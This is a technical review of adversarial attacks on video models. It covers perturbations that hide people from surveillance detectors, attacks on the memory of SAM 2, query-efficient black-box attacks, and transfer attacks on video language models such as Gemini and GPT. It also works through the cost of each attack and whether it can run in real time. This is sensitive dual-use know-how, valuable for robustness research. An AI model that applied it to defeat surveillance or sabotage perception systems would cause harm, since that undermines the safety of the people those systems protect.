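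Altering a single frame has other drawbacks. Mu and colleagues found that added noise may stop working after the video is compressed and decompressed, although their pixel shifts still worked. A larger change to one frame is also easier to see in a still image, but apparently not when the video is playing. Hwang and colleagues showed pairs of original and attacked videos to 15 people, who reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos.

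### One perturbation for every frame

The attacker can also compute one perturbation the size of a single frame and add it to every frame. This removes the flicker that weakens perturbations optimised frame by frame, and makes the perturbation harder to average away. Tang and colleagues found that perturbations specific to each frame had a negligible effect on video question-answering models, which they attribute to the way those models combine frames over time.

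Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, tested a shared perturbation on surveillance footage. The aim was to make an object detector, Mask R-CNN, lose the people and vehicles it would normally find. For a video of B frames the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L\big(f(x_b+\delta),\, f(x_b)\big) \;+\; \sum_{c=1}^{3}\Big(\lambda_1\lVert\delta^{c}\rVert_{*} + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert\delta^{c}\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

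Here f is the detector, and the loss L is high when the detector's output on the altered frame differs from its output on the clean one. The index c runs over the three colours. The nuclear norm penalises the perturbation's complexity, and the last term penalises its overall size.

The singular value decomposition writes any grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, with a strength called a singular value. The nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths, and penalising it pushes most of them to zero. This leaves a grid made of only a few patterns, which is said to have low rank. For a frame of 768 by 576 pixels, one colour of an unrestricted perturbation has 442,368 values, while a single pattern needs only 768 + 576 + 1 = 1,345.

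Low-rank patterns resemble a scene's fixed background more than they resemble people moving through it, so the resulting changes are mostly in the background. Changes there look less suspicious than patches that follow a pedestrian.

The footage came from the standard surveillance dataset PETS 2009, cameras in a university building, and webcams at a road junction in Coldwater, Michigan. Jacob and colleagues reduced the Coldwater frames to 960 by 440 pixels to limit computation. The table shows the number of boxes the detector drew on the attacked video as a share of the number it drew on the clean video, so 0 means it drew no boxes on the attacked video.

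| Attack | Iterations | PETS 2009 | Coldwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method (AO-Exp) | 100 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| New method, one pattern per colour | 50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Low-rank PGD, 10% of full rank | 100 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Low-rank PGD, full rank | 100 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Frank–Wolfe method | 30 | 1.04 | 0.82 |

The new method removed 94% of the boxes on PETS 2009 and 81% at Coldwater. Restricting it to one pattern per colour made the perturbation much simpler but left more than 40% of the boxes in place. At Coldwater, this restricted version did worse than full-rank PGD.

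Jacob and colleagues also describe their method as significantly more efficient than earlier attacks based on the nuclear norm, but the main results table they cite as evidence reports box overlap, box ratios and perturbation size, not running times. The iteration counts don't establish the claim either. The full method uses as many iterations as low-rank PGD, and each one includes a singular value decomposition for every colour channel, which low-rank PGD avoids by updating the columns and rows directly.

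The detector passes probably take most of the time. Mask R-CNN processes one frame at a time, so each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass for every frame the attacker includes. An average PETS scene has 795 frames. Using all of them for 100 iterations would take 79,500 pairs of passes, the same as attacking each frame separately for 100 iterations. The attacker saves computation only by reusing the perturbation on frames that weren't used to compute it.

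The method also assumes a static camera, because the pattern has to stay aligned with the background. Many surveillance cameras are static, so the assumption suits surveillance better than it suits cars or drones. Jacob and colleagues add that the results are sensitive to the penalty weights, which may need tuning for each task. Any trial runs for tuning add computation.

### One frame against a tracker's memory

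Recent video models have memory again, which brings back the carry-over that Wei and colleagues exploited. Meta's SAM 2, for example, outlines a chosen object throughout a video. The user marks the object in the first frame, and the model stores information about it in a memory that it uses and updates at later frames.

Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, attacked SAM 2 in two ways. The first attack applies a single perturbation to every frame of the video, with a budget of 8/255. The second alters only the frame in which the user marks the object, with a budget of 4/255. Both use 10 iterations to push the model towards "distractors", other regions of the scene that it might mistake for the object.

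Tracking quality is the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, where 1 is perfect. On 104 sequences of 100 frames each, it fell from 0.836 without an attack to 0.420 with the shared perturbation. Altering only the first frame lowered it to 0.076 with half the budget. The two attacks also caused different errors. After the one-frame attack, the model predicted no object in 66% of the frames where one was visible, compared with 16% for the shared perturbation.

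The one-frame attack can also be much cheaper. At every iteration the attacker runs two copies of the tracker, one on clean frames and one on attacked frames, to see which distractors gain influence. For the shared perturbation both copies cover the whole 100-frame video. For the one-frame attack the attacker chooses how many frames to run. The number of frames processed follows from these settings:

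| Attack | Frames run per copy | Frames processed in 10 iterations | Tracking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perturbation | 100 | 2,000 | 0.420 |
| First frame only | 20 | 400 | 0.076 |
| First frame only | 10 | 200 | 0.101 |
| First frame only | 1 | 20 | 0.131 |

The version that needs the least computation processes a hundredth as many frames as the shared perturbation and does far more damage. It is also the only one-frame version that doesn't need later frames, which a live attacker wouldn't have yet. Running fewer iterations also saves work. With 20 frames per copy, five iterations instead of ten still reduced quality to 0.119, while 15 reduced it to 0.071.

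These savings depend on timing. The attacker has to alter the frame in which the user marks the object before the tracker reads it, and an attacker who misses that frame has to wait until someone marks an object again. A shared perturbation can start working at any point and may last longer than the footage used to compute it. Gebremedhin and colleagues computed one on the first 100 frames of ten videos and applied it unchanged to windows of up to 1,000 frames. Tracking quality recovered by 28.7%, so the perturbation kept much of its effect.

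### Dense, sparse and shared perturbations compared

Suppose an attacker runs 20 iterations of PGD on a clip of 32 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels. The comparison below assumes roughly 35 milliseconds per step, as estimated above for the faster ViViT model.

| Perturbation | Variables | Frames per pass | Pairs of passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, all 32 frames | 4,816,896 | 32 | 20 | 0.7 s |
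| Sparse, 4 known frames | 602,112 | 32 | 20 | 0.7 s |
| Sparse, 1 known frame | 150,528 | 32 | 20 | 0.7 s |
| Sparse, 1 frame, all 32 positions tried | 150,528 per trial | 32 | 640 | 22 s |
| Shared by all frames | 150,528 | 32 | 20 | 0.7 s |
| Shared, one pattern per colour | 1,347 | 32 | 20 | 0.7 s |
| Dense, clip shortened to 16 frames | 2,408,448 | 16 | 20 | about 0.35 s |

The number of variables falls by a factor of more than 3,500 between the first row and the sixth, but the time stays the same because every pass still covers all 32 frames. For a shared perturbation, the gradient is simply the sum of the gradients for the individual frames:

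$$\nabla_{\delta} L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{x_t} L$$

Adding up 32 arrays takes almost no time compared with running the model. The low-rank version also needs some extra arithmetic, which the table doesn't include.

The attack in the last row has more variables than any of the sparse or shared attacks, but it is the fastest because each pass covers half as many frames. It requires the model to accept shorter clips and the attack's effect to carry over into the frames the attacker left out.

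Altering only a few frames can reduce the computation per pass in models that process each frame separately before combining them. An attacker who alters one frame out of 40 could compute the image features of the other 39 once and reuse them at every iteration, so only the altered frame would go through the image network again. The saving is smaller in a 3D convolutional network, because the first layer mixes neighbouring frames and each further layer spreads the change to more of the clip.

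The number of iterations can also rise or fall. On I3D, successful attacks on the first frame took an average of 44 iterations with noise alone and 12 with noise and pixel shifts. Successful attacks on a well-chosen frame took an average of 6.5. All three attacks altered one frame out of 40, so the number of frames altered can't explain the difference.

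## How many queries does an attack need when the model is closed?

An attacker who can't read the model's parameters can still estimate the gradient by submitting clips and reading the scores. Published attacks on video classifiers have needed from a few hundred to more than 100,000 queries per video, and most of the research is aimed at lowering that number. Some recent attacks use no queries because they compute the perturbation on a different model, but the attacker can't be sure it will work on the target.

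### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct method would be to change one number in the clip, submit the clip and see how the score changes. For a C3D clip, that would take 602,112 queries for a single gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead change all the numbers at once, in random patterns:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x+\sigma u_i,\, y)\; u_i$$

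The attacker computes the loss L from the score the model returns. Each u_i is a random pattern of the same shape as the clip, σ sets how strongly the attacker adds it, and n is the number of samples. The estimate ĝ is a weighted average of the patterns, with more weight on those that produced a higher loss.

Attackers usually draw each pattern u together with its negative, −u. Suppose the loss is 0.52 when the attacker adds u and 0.48 when they subtract it. The pair contributes 0.52u − 0.48u = 0.04u to the estimate, which moves it slightly towards u.

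Every sample is a different clip and needs its own query. AstFocus, the 2023 attack by Wei and colleagues that selects frames and patches, uses 60 samples, so each step of PGD takes 60 queries. The gradient changes after each step, so the attacker has to draw 60 new patterns. Twenty steps take 1,200 queries. In a tuning test on 20 videos, using more samples per step made the attack more reliable, but the total number of queries was lowest with 60 samples.

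Even with this many queries, the gradient estimates are poor. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports their cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A pixel-by-pixel NES estimate scored 0.0030.

Geometry predicts a value about that low. With m random patterns and d numbers to estimate, the similarity is roughly √(m/d). The pixel-by-pixel attack used 48 pairs, and a clip of 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels has 4.8 million numbers, so the similarity should be about 0.0032. The attack still works because a step that moves slightly more values the right way than the wrong way can have a large total effect over millions of values. To double the similarity, the attacker needs four times as many queries or a quarter as many numbers to estimate. Most researchers have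 tried to estimate fewer numbers.

### Reducing the number of unknowns

Jiang and colleagues describe V-BAD as the first black-box attack on video models. At each step, the attacker uses publicly available image classifiers to compute a provisional perturbation for every frame, then divides it into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. The attacker estimates one weight for each patch rather than a value for each pixel. The weight sets how strongly to apply the perturbation there and whether to reverse it. A 32-frame clip has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights, which the attacker estimates with 48 queries per step.

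On UCF-101, V-BAD needed an average of 3,642 queries to fool I3D, compared with 11,571 for the pixel-by-pixel version. Against an image network combined with an LSTM, it needed 784 instead of 12,628. Much of the saving came from using image classifiers to supply the patterns in the patches. In a smaller test, V-BAD needed 49,797 queries with these patterns and 107,499 with random ones.

Targeted attacks took far more queries, 60,687 against I3D and 84,294 against the LSTM model. One difficulty is that the attacker in this test sees only the top label and its score, so the target label has to stay on top for the attacker to read its score. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of the target class and gradually moves it towards the video the attacker wants mislabeled.

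Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, limited the search to key frames and to salient regions, the parts of a frame that stand out from their surroundings. An image-processing method finds the regions from the video alone, without queries, but finding the key frames requires them. The attacker starts with a video that the model labels differently from the original, puts back one original frame at a time and checks whether the model still gives the wrong label. If it does, with a high score, that frame can probably stay unaltered.

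The table gives the median number of queries against C3D on UCF-101, where all the attacks succeeded.

| Area searched | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 17,998 | 207,945 |
| Key frames | 16,292 | 313,229 |
| Key frames and salient regions | 12,940 | 167,217 |

Selecting frames reduced the number of queries by 9% in the untargeted attack but increased it by 51% in the targeted one. Wei and colleagues found that searching for key frames used about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones.

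If the second share holds for C3D, finding the frames took about 124,500 of the 313,229 queries. The remaining 188,700 or so are about 19,200 fewer than the 207,945 that the attack on the whole video needed, but finding the frames took more than six times as many queries as that saved. Using the salient regions reduced the number of queries in both kinds of attack, but in the targeted attack the mean change per pixel rose from 9.1 levels to 10.9.

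*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) introduces GEO-TRAP, an attack that doesn't need to search for key frames. It reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that the perturbation changes simply from frame to frame. The attacker draws one frame of random noise, then shifts and resizes it for each frame of the clip. Three numbers describe each shift and resizing, so a 16-frame C3D clip needs 37,632 + 16 × 3 = 37,680 random numbers instead of 602,112. Versions that also allowed rotation or skew tended to need more queries.

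GEO-TRAP also uses only two queries per step. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient, submits one clip with a new pattern added to that estimate and one with it subtracted, and corrects the estimate using the difference between the two results. The next step starts from the corrected estimate, which retains information from earlier queries.

On Jester, a collection of hand gestures, GEO-TRAP fooled SlowFast on every video with an average of 521 queries, or about 260 steps. An earlier attack that moved the noise along with the motion in the original video needed 1,906. On UCF-101, GEO-TRAP needed 1,547 queries against SlowFast and 11,490 against C3D, where 14% of the attacks failed. Targeted attacks on UCF-101 averaged from 21,878 queries against SlowFast to 141,629 against TPN, where only 40% succeeded.

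### Learning where to search

AstFocus uses two small networks to choose where to search, because there are too many combinations of frames and patches to try them all. One network picks the key frames, with a setting that favours about ten per video. The other picks a patch of 65 by 65 pixels in each frame. The attacker then has to estimate about 10 × 65 × 65 × 3 = 126,750 values, roughly a fifth of those in a C3D clip.

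Both networks learn during the attack through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earn higher rewards more likely. They share a reward that rises as the correct label's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong label. The patch network gets an extra reward for patches that contain the outlines of objects. The frame network gets extra rewards for choosing few frames and for choosing frames that represent the whole video.

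The attacker updates both networks after every PGD step, using a score already needed to check whether the attack has succeeded, so the learning adds computation but hardly any queries. In an untargeted attack, the shared reward requires the score of the second-ranked label. This is slightly more information than the paper assumes the attacker has, which is only the top label and its score.

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of AstFocus separately on C3D, using 20 videos of human movements from the dataset HMDB-51 and repeating each test five times:

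| Area searched | Videos fooled | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 73.3% | 3,662 |
| Learned choice of patches | 88.3% | 2,670 |
| Learned choice of frames | 93.3% | 2,757 |
| Learned choice of both | 100% | 2,227 |
| Random choice of both | 86.7% | 2,632 |

The full method needed 1,435 fewer queries than a search of the whole video, a reduction of 39% (about 36% according to the paper's text). Choosing frames and patches at random saved 1,030 queries, so nearly three quarters of the saving came from searching a smaller area. Learning which frames and patches to choose made a larger difference to the success rate, which was 13 percentage points higher than with random choice.

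AstFocus's networks learned little from the target model's answers alone. With only the shared reward, which is based on those answers, the attack needed an average of 3,780 queries and fooled the model on 76.7% of the videos. That is worse than random choice and about the same as searching the whole video. Adding the reward for object outlines lowered the average to 2,690 queries, and adding the rewards for the choice of frames lowered it to 2,227. The most useful guidance came from general assumptions about which parts of a video matter, which the attacker can apply without any queries.

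AstFocus also needs more queries against a model hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked videos. When Wei and colleagues attacked a C3D model trained this way, the average number of queries on HMDB-51 rose from 3,628 to 7,005 and the success rate fell from 92% to 60%.

### Why fewer queries can take longer

Wei and colleagues also compared seven attacks on 100 videos from UCF-101. The table shows results for four of them against TSM, an image network adapted so that neighbouring frames exchange information. Times are averages per video.

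| Attack | Untargeted queries | Fooled | Seconds | Targeted queries | Fooled | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstFocus | 1,138 | 96% | 24.6 | 8,064 | 100% | 274.5 |
| V-BAD | 2,803 | 84% | 31.2 | 15,304 | 63% | 201.7 |
| GEO-TRAP | 3,782 | 88% | 87.2 | 11,494 | 84% | 247.6 |
| Heuristic attack | 10,657 | 40% | 212.9 | over the limit | – | – |

In the untargeted test, AstFocus needed the fewest queries and the least time, but it still took 24.6 seconds, or 738 frame intervals at 30 frames per second.

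In the targeted test, AstFocus needed about half as many queries as V-BAD but took 36% longer. Dividing time by queries gives 34 milliseconds per query for AstFocus and 13 for V-BAD. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to AstFocus's two networks, which choose frames and patches and learn from the result at every step. But AstFocus was faster against TSN, another classifier, where a targeted attack took 272.9 seconds, compared with 394.6 for V-BAD.

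The averages also include failed attacks, and the limit for an untargeted attack was 15,000 queries. If every failed attack reached that limit, V-BAD's 16 failures used 240,000 of its 280,300 queries, and its 84 successes averaged about 480 queries each. By the same calculation, AstFocus's successes averaged about 560. AstFocus's lower overall average would then come entirely from failing less often.

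Query counts from different papers are even harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues allowed 300,000 queries per video and left failed attacks out of their averages. Li and colleagues allowed 60,000 for untargeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted ones, while Wei and colleagues allowed 15,000 and 30,000 respectively. The original tests also used different perturbation budgets, about 13/255 for V-BAD and 10/255 for GEO-TRAP.

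Query limits don't explain all the differences. GEO-TRAP needed an average of 1,547 queries against SlowFast on UCF-101 in its own paper but 4,334 in the AstFocus comparison, even though the comparison's lower limit should have reduced the average. Differences in the model versions, videos and settings probably matter too.

### How network delay and rate limits turn queries into time

The times in the table come from laboratory tests in which the researchers ran the target model themselves. Querying a remote service adds network delay, and the service may limit the number of queries. Jiang and colleagues considered large numbers of queries impractical because of the time and money required.

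A delay matters less when the attacker can send more queries at once. The 60 queries in one AstFocus step don't depend on each other, so the attacker can send them all together if the service allows it, but needs the answers before sending the next 60. A GEO-TRAP attacker can send only two queries before waiting for answers.

The table applies this to the untargeted attacks on TSM, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds and, separately, a limit of one query per second. It excludes computing time and any extra query to check the label after a step.

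| Attack | Queries per step | One query at a time | Each step's queries together | One query per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstFocus | 60 | 114 s | 1.9 s | 19 min |
| V-BAD | 48 | 280 s | 5.8 s | 47 min |
| GEO-TRAP | 2 | 378 s | 189 s | 63 min |

When an attacker can send queries in parallel, the delay depends on the number of steps, so GEO-TRAP's use of few queries per step becomes a disadvantage. Under a rate limit, only the total number of queries matters.

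In the targeted attack on TSM, AstFocus took 73 seconds longer than V-BAD in the laboratory but sent 7,240 fewer queries. If the attacker sends queries one at a time, an extra delay of about 10 milliseconds per query is also enough to make AstFocus the faster attack.

Uploading the clips takes time as well. An uncompressed C3D clip is about 0.6 megabytes, and AstFocus needed an average of 4,224 queries against C3D on UCF-101, so the average attack would upload about 2.5 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, the upload takes almost three and a half minutes. Compressing the clips would shorten it but could also blur the small differences between samples that the estimate depends on.

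### Attacks that send no queries

Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) avoid both queries and iterations in *FeatureFool*. They take an unrelated video, find the frame with the most motion, and use their own copy of an open classifier to compute a map of the pixels that most influence its output. They scale this map down and add it to every frame of the video they want the target model to misread. Choosing the unrelated video at random worked about as well as choosing one similar to the altered video.

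FeatureFool fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of videos when the attacker's copy had the same architecture and training data as the target. The rate was 64% to 68% when the architecture differed and 64% to 70% when the training data differed. Only one of the two differed in each test, but someone attacking a closed model may know neither. For comparison, a query attack that adds transparent scrolling comments to the video reached 72% against C3D on UCF-101 with an average of 3,968 queries.

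FeatureFool's perturbation is also larger than the usual budget of 8/255 allows. Tang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how close the altered video is to the original, of about 29 decibels for C3D. This corresponds to a typical change of about 9 levels per value, whereas a budget of 8/255 would keep the ratio above 30 decibels. Part of FeatureFool's success may therefore come from making larger changes.

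*From Pretrain to Pain* presents TVA, an attack that uses an open foundation model as its surrogate. This is the large model, trained on general video, that the target system was built on. The perturbation changes the foundation model's internal description of the video, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the final system does with that description. TVA also makes the descriptions of neighbouring frames less similar, because video models rely on continuity between frames.

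This works best when the developer has left the foundation model unchanged. If the developer has trained it further, the surrogate's gradient no longer matches the target's. Lu and colleagues write the difference between the two as

$$\nabla L\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i\big)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\Big)$$

where f_i is the original layer i and h_i is the change that further training made to it. The backward pass multiplies the layers' gradients together, so even small changes in many layers can add up to a large mismatch.

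Their results fit this explanation. With momentum, a common addition to PGD-like attacks, TVA reduced the mean average precision of ActionFormer and two other detectors built on an unchanged foundation model from about 50 to below 0.5. AdaTAD, which uses a further-trained version of the foundation model, fell from 53.17 to 4.07. The simpler attack with momentum alone reduced the three detectors to about 7 and AdaTAD to 19.18.

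TVA needs no queries, but it needs many passes through the surrogate. Lu and colleagues timed several attacks on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, using the open model SigLIP as the surrogate. The last two columns show how often each attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one on MVBench, a set of video-understanding tasks. The surrogate was SigLIP for LLaVA-NeXT and LanguageBind, another open model, for VideoLLaVA.

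| Attack | Samples per iteration | Seconds per video | LLaVA-NeXT | VideoLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (similar to PGD) | 1 | 10.17 | 33.7% | 29.5% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 1 | 9.83 | 51.5% | 25.8% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 3 | 26.83 | 35.6% | 15.8% |
| SIM (rescales pixel values) | 5 | 44.00 | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| TVA | 1 | 9.83 | 52.8% | 42.1% |

BSR and SIM use their extra samples to find perturbations that depend less on the surrogate, but here the extra computation rarely helped. SIM took more than four times as long as I-FGSM and did worse against both targets. TVA's extra loss terms added no measurable time.

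An attacker can't tell from the surrogate alone how well a perturbation will transfer, because that also depends on the target model and the task. MI-FGSM was almost as good as TVA against LLaVA-NeXT but far behind it against VideoLLaVA. TVA changed 79% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers about fine-grained actions but only 13% of those about whether an object was present.

Closed commercial models were harder to fool. On questions about which action a video shows, TVA changed 76% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With twice that budget, it changed 48.8% of the correct answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. An attacker with query access can use the model's output to keep adjusting a perturbation until the label changes or the queries run out, but one who relies on transfer alone can't see whether a perturbation failed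 and so can't correct it.

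## Can a perturbation be computed while the video is running?

At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each 16-frame clip, with no overlap between clips, has 533 milliseconds per clip. The times given in earlier sections are much longer: 2.26 seconds for the fastest model in VCR-Bench, about 10 seconds for the transfer attack TVA, and 24.6 seconds for the query attack AstFocus against TSM.

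These three times are only roughly comparable, because the hardware and clip lengths differ and the AstFocus figure includes more than a thousand queries. But all three are at least four times too long, and an attacker who is too slow falls further behind with every clip. If a clip takes A seconds to attack and a new one arrives every C seconds, then

$$D_{n+1} = \max(0,\; D_n + A - C)$$

where D_n is how long clip n waits before the attacker can start on it. With C = 0.533 seconds, the delay grows as follows:

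| Time per clip | Delay added by each clip | Delay after one minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| 2.26 s | 1.73 s | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 s | 9.47 s | 18 minutes |
| 24.6 s | 24.1 s | 45 minutes |

The attack by Tang and colleagues deliberately causes the same kind of build-up in a driving-assistance model that can't start a new request until it has finished the last one.

The attacker can stop the delay from growing by skipping clips. At 2.26 seconds of computation per clip, the attacker could attack only one clip in five, and each perturbation would still not be ready until more than two seconds after its clip ended.

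Some systems give the attacker more time because they read fewer frames. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), traffic monitoring needs at least 10 frames per second, but 2 or 3 are enough for monitoring people who pass through an area. The interval between frames is at most 100 milliseconds for traffic and 333 to 500 milliseconds for people.

### Why speed alone isn't enough

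A live attacker also has limited information, as described earlier. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) notes that when a frame arrives, an object tracker has already processed the earlier frames, and the later ones don't exist yet.

When a classifier uses 16-frame clips with a stride of 1, it has already received 15 of the 16 frames by the time the last one arrives. A live attacker therefore has to choose the change to frame 1 before seeing frame 2, and can't optimise the changes to all 16 frames jointly. The attacker could hold back 16 frames, attack them together and then release them, but this would delay the video by at least 533 milliseconds, plus computation time.

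The speech experiment by Gong and colleagues gives some idea of how much less often an attack succeeds when it is computed live. They added five short bursts of noise to one-second voice commands to fool a system that recognises them. A slow search with access to the whole recording timed the bursts well enough to fool the system up to 90.5% of the time. They then trained a network to imitate the search using only the audio received so far, and it succeeded up to 43.5% of the time.

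Most of that loss seems to come from the network imitating the slow search imperfectly, rather than from having to act before hearing the whole command. The network's timing differed from the search's by 0.1135 seconds on average when it worked live, and by 0.1091 seconds when it had heard the whole command. The relative importance of these two causes could be different in video, since the attacker has to choose millions of pixel values instead of five moments.

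### Fewer steps from a better starting point

The simplest way to save time is to take fewer gradient steps. Guo and colleagues tested this on trackers that take a template image of the chosen object from the first frame and look for it in a small search region of each later frame. The attacker wanted the tracker to follow a false path, and succeeded on a frame if the tracker's output was within 20 pixels of that path. The table shows results for their smallest tracker.

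| Attack | Steps per frame | Time per frame | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on every frame | 1 | 56.2 ms | 8.0% |
| Ten steps on every frame | 10 | 326.0 ms | 69.6% |
| Ten steps on a random tenth of frames, reused in between | 0.95 | 39.1 ms | 17.8% |
| SPARK | 2.25 | 62.1 ms | 78.9% |

A single-step attack was too weak and still took longer than a frame interval. Reusing an old perturbation unchanged was faster but also mostly failed, because the scene had changed.

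SPARK starts from the perturbation for the previous frame and adds a small correction:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here E_t is the perturbation for frame t and ε_t is the correction. Neighbouring frames are so similar that two steps are usually enough to find the correction. Every 30 frames the attacker discards the accumulated perturbation and starts again with ten steps, so the average is (10 + 29 × 2) / 30, or about 2.3 steps per frame.

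Guo and colleagues also tested a PGD-like attack with the same schedule of steps as SPARK but without the accumulated perturbation. It succeeded on 38.8% of frames, compared with 74.6% for SPARK, so starting from the accumulated perturbation nearly doubled the success rate. Against a tracker built on a much deeper network, however, SPARK's success rate was only 23.8%.

SPARK's average of 62.1 milliseconds per frame is still almost twice the frame interval, and restarts take much longer. At about 28 milliseconds per step, a restart of ten steps takes about 280 milliseconds, during which the camera delivers eight more frames.

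SPARK attacks a tracker that reads one frame at a time, whereas each step of an attack on a clip classifier has to process the whole clip. With a stride of 8, an attacker has time for seven steps before the next clip is due, at the 35 milliseconds per step estimated earlier for the faster ViViT model. That might be enough, since four steps were enough against ActionFormer. But each clip would contain eight new frames, and the rest would have moved to different positions. The previous clip's perturbation would therefore be a worse starting point than the previous frame's is for a tracker, though Guo and colleagues' results don't show how much worse.

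*ROOM* prepares the starting point for PGD before the stream begins. The attacker takes a set of images from one class, computes a perturbation for each that makes the model misclassify it as a chosen wrong class, and keeps the perturbation that correlates best with the others. When a new image of that class arrives, PGD starts from the stored perturbation and stops when the time runs out. The attacker needs a stored perturbation for every pair of original and target classes, which would be 20 for the five actions in NVIDIA's sample program.

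On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this attack processed 16 images per second, or one every 62.5 milliseconds, with a 60% success rate on a K80, an old data-centre GPU. Ordinary PGD took 1.6 seconds per image at the same success rate, about 26 times as long.

The same paper's results for a fixed number of steps suggest a much smaller gain. They use a slightly larger perturbation budget, and success here means any image that the model got wrong:

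| Starting point | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 25% | 66% | 84% |
| Random noise | 28% | 72% | 88% |
| Stored perturbation | 44% | 79% | 92% |

Ordinary PGD passes 60% within three steps, so a better starting point could save two steps at most. That would make the attack up to three times as fast, not 26 times. The stored perturbation helps most when a live attacker has time for only one step. These results are for single images, and a stored perturbation for a clip would also have to line up with the clip's first frame.

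### Networks that output a perturbation in one pass

An attacker can avoid computing gradient steps during the stream by training a second network beforehand, called a generator, to take a frame and output a perturbation. Training requires many passes through the target model or a surrogate. During the stream, each frame needs only one forward pass through the generator, which can be much smaller than the target.

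*Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) reports that an earlier generator, CSA, took 8 milliseconds per search region on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, about a quarter of a frame interval. The tracker SiamRPN++ was within 20 pixels of the object in 91% of frames without the attack and 48% with it, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A generator can therefore keep up with a camera, at least when the attacker had full access to the tracker while training the generator.

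In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to attack models that answer questions about videos. They trained it first on captioned images, then on questions about images, and finally on videos. The first stage took 1.4 million steps on eight A800 GPUs, with 64 images per step, or about 90 million images in all. The surrogate was a small open model, and the attack sends no queries to its targets.

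The paper says the generator can process "multi-minute videos within seconds", but gives no time per frame. The generator takes up to 300 frames in one batch, which is ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second, so an attacker who waited for a full batch would be ten seconds late. Because the generator treats each frame as a separate image, it could in principle run on one frame at a time. But a GPU often takes much less time per frame on a large batch than on a single frame, so the batch speed doesn't show whether the generator would meet a 33-millisecond deadline.

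Working frame by frame also didn't produce the flicker described earlier. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each perturbation matched the previous one after shifting it to follow the motion in the video. A perfect match scores 1. Their generator scored 0.84, and an older one scored −5.99. They attribute the higher score to the final stage of training, in which each batch contained frames from a single video.

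The damage was modest, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows scores on a video-understanding benchmark for four of the seven models tested, including two commercial models of the time. X-Transfer is a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every frame without further computation.

| Model | No attack | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
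| QwenVL-2.5 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

CAVALRY-V lowered the seven models' scores by between 6% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues report a 22.8% average improvement, which is relative to the drop from the best competing attack. The fixed pattern's total drop across the seven models was nearly four fifths of CAVALRY-V's, so adapting the perturbation to each frame gained fairly little here.

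*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) attacks models that estimate how each part of a picture moves between frames. It similarly divides the work between a slow search done in advance and a small network that runs during the attack, trained on examples the search produced. The network computes each output from its own previous output without using the current frame, so it doesn't adapt to the scene as CSA does. The experiments used a 30-frame-per-second camera and a moving target on a laboratory track, and the paper reports no measured latency.

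### One perturbation from a tracker's first image

Nakka and Salzmann run their generator only once per video. It takes the tracker's template and outputs one perturbation, which the attacker adds to the search region of every later frame. The computation takes 8 milliseconds, so it can finish before the second frame arrives, and adding the result to later frames takes almost no time.

They compared this with CSA on OTB100, a standard set of 100 tracking videos. The table shows results for SiamRPN++ with a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of frames in which the tracker was within 20 pixels of the object.

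| Attack | Average computation per video | Object still tracked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% |
| CSA, template only | 3 ms | 80.9% |
| CSA, template and every frame | 4,720 ms | 48.4% |
| One perturbation, basic training | 8 ms | 54.0% |
| One perturbation, full training | 8 ms | 18.3% |

The attack that needed about 600 times less computation did far more damage, but mostly because Nakka and Salzmann trained their generator differently. Basic training optimizes the generator to lower the tracker's confidence in the true object. Full training also optimizes it to raise the tracker's confidence in a particular wrong place, so that the search region drifts away. With basic training alone, reusing the perturbation was slightly less effective than running CSA on every frame.

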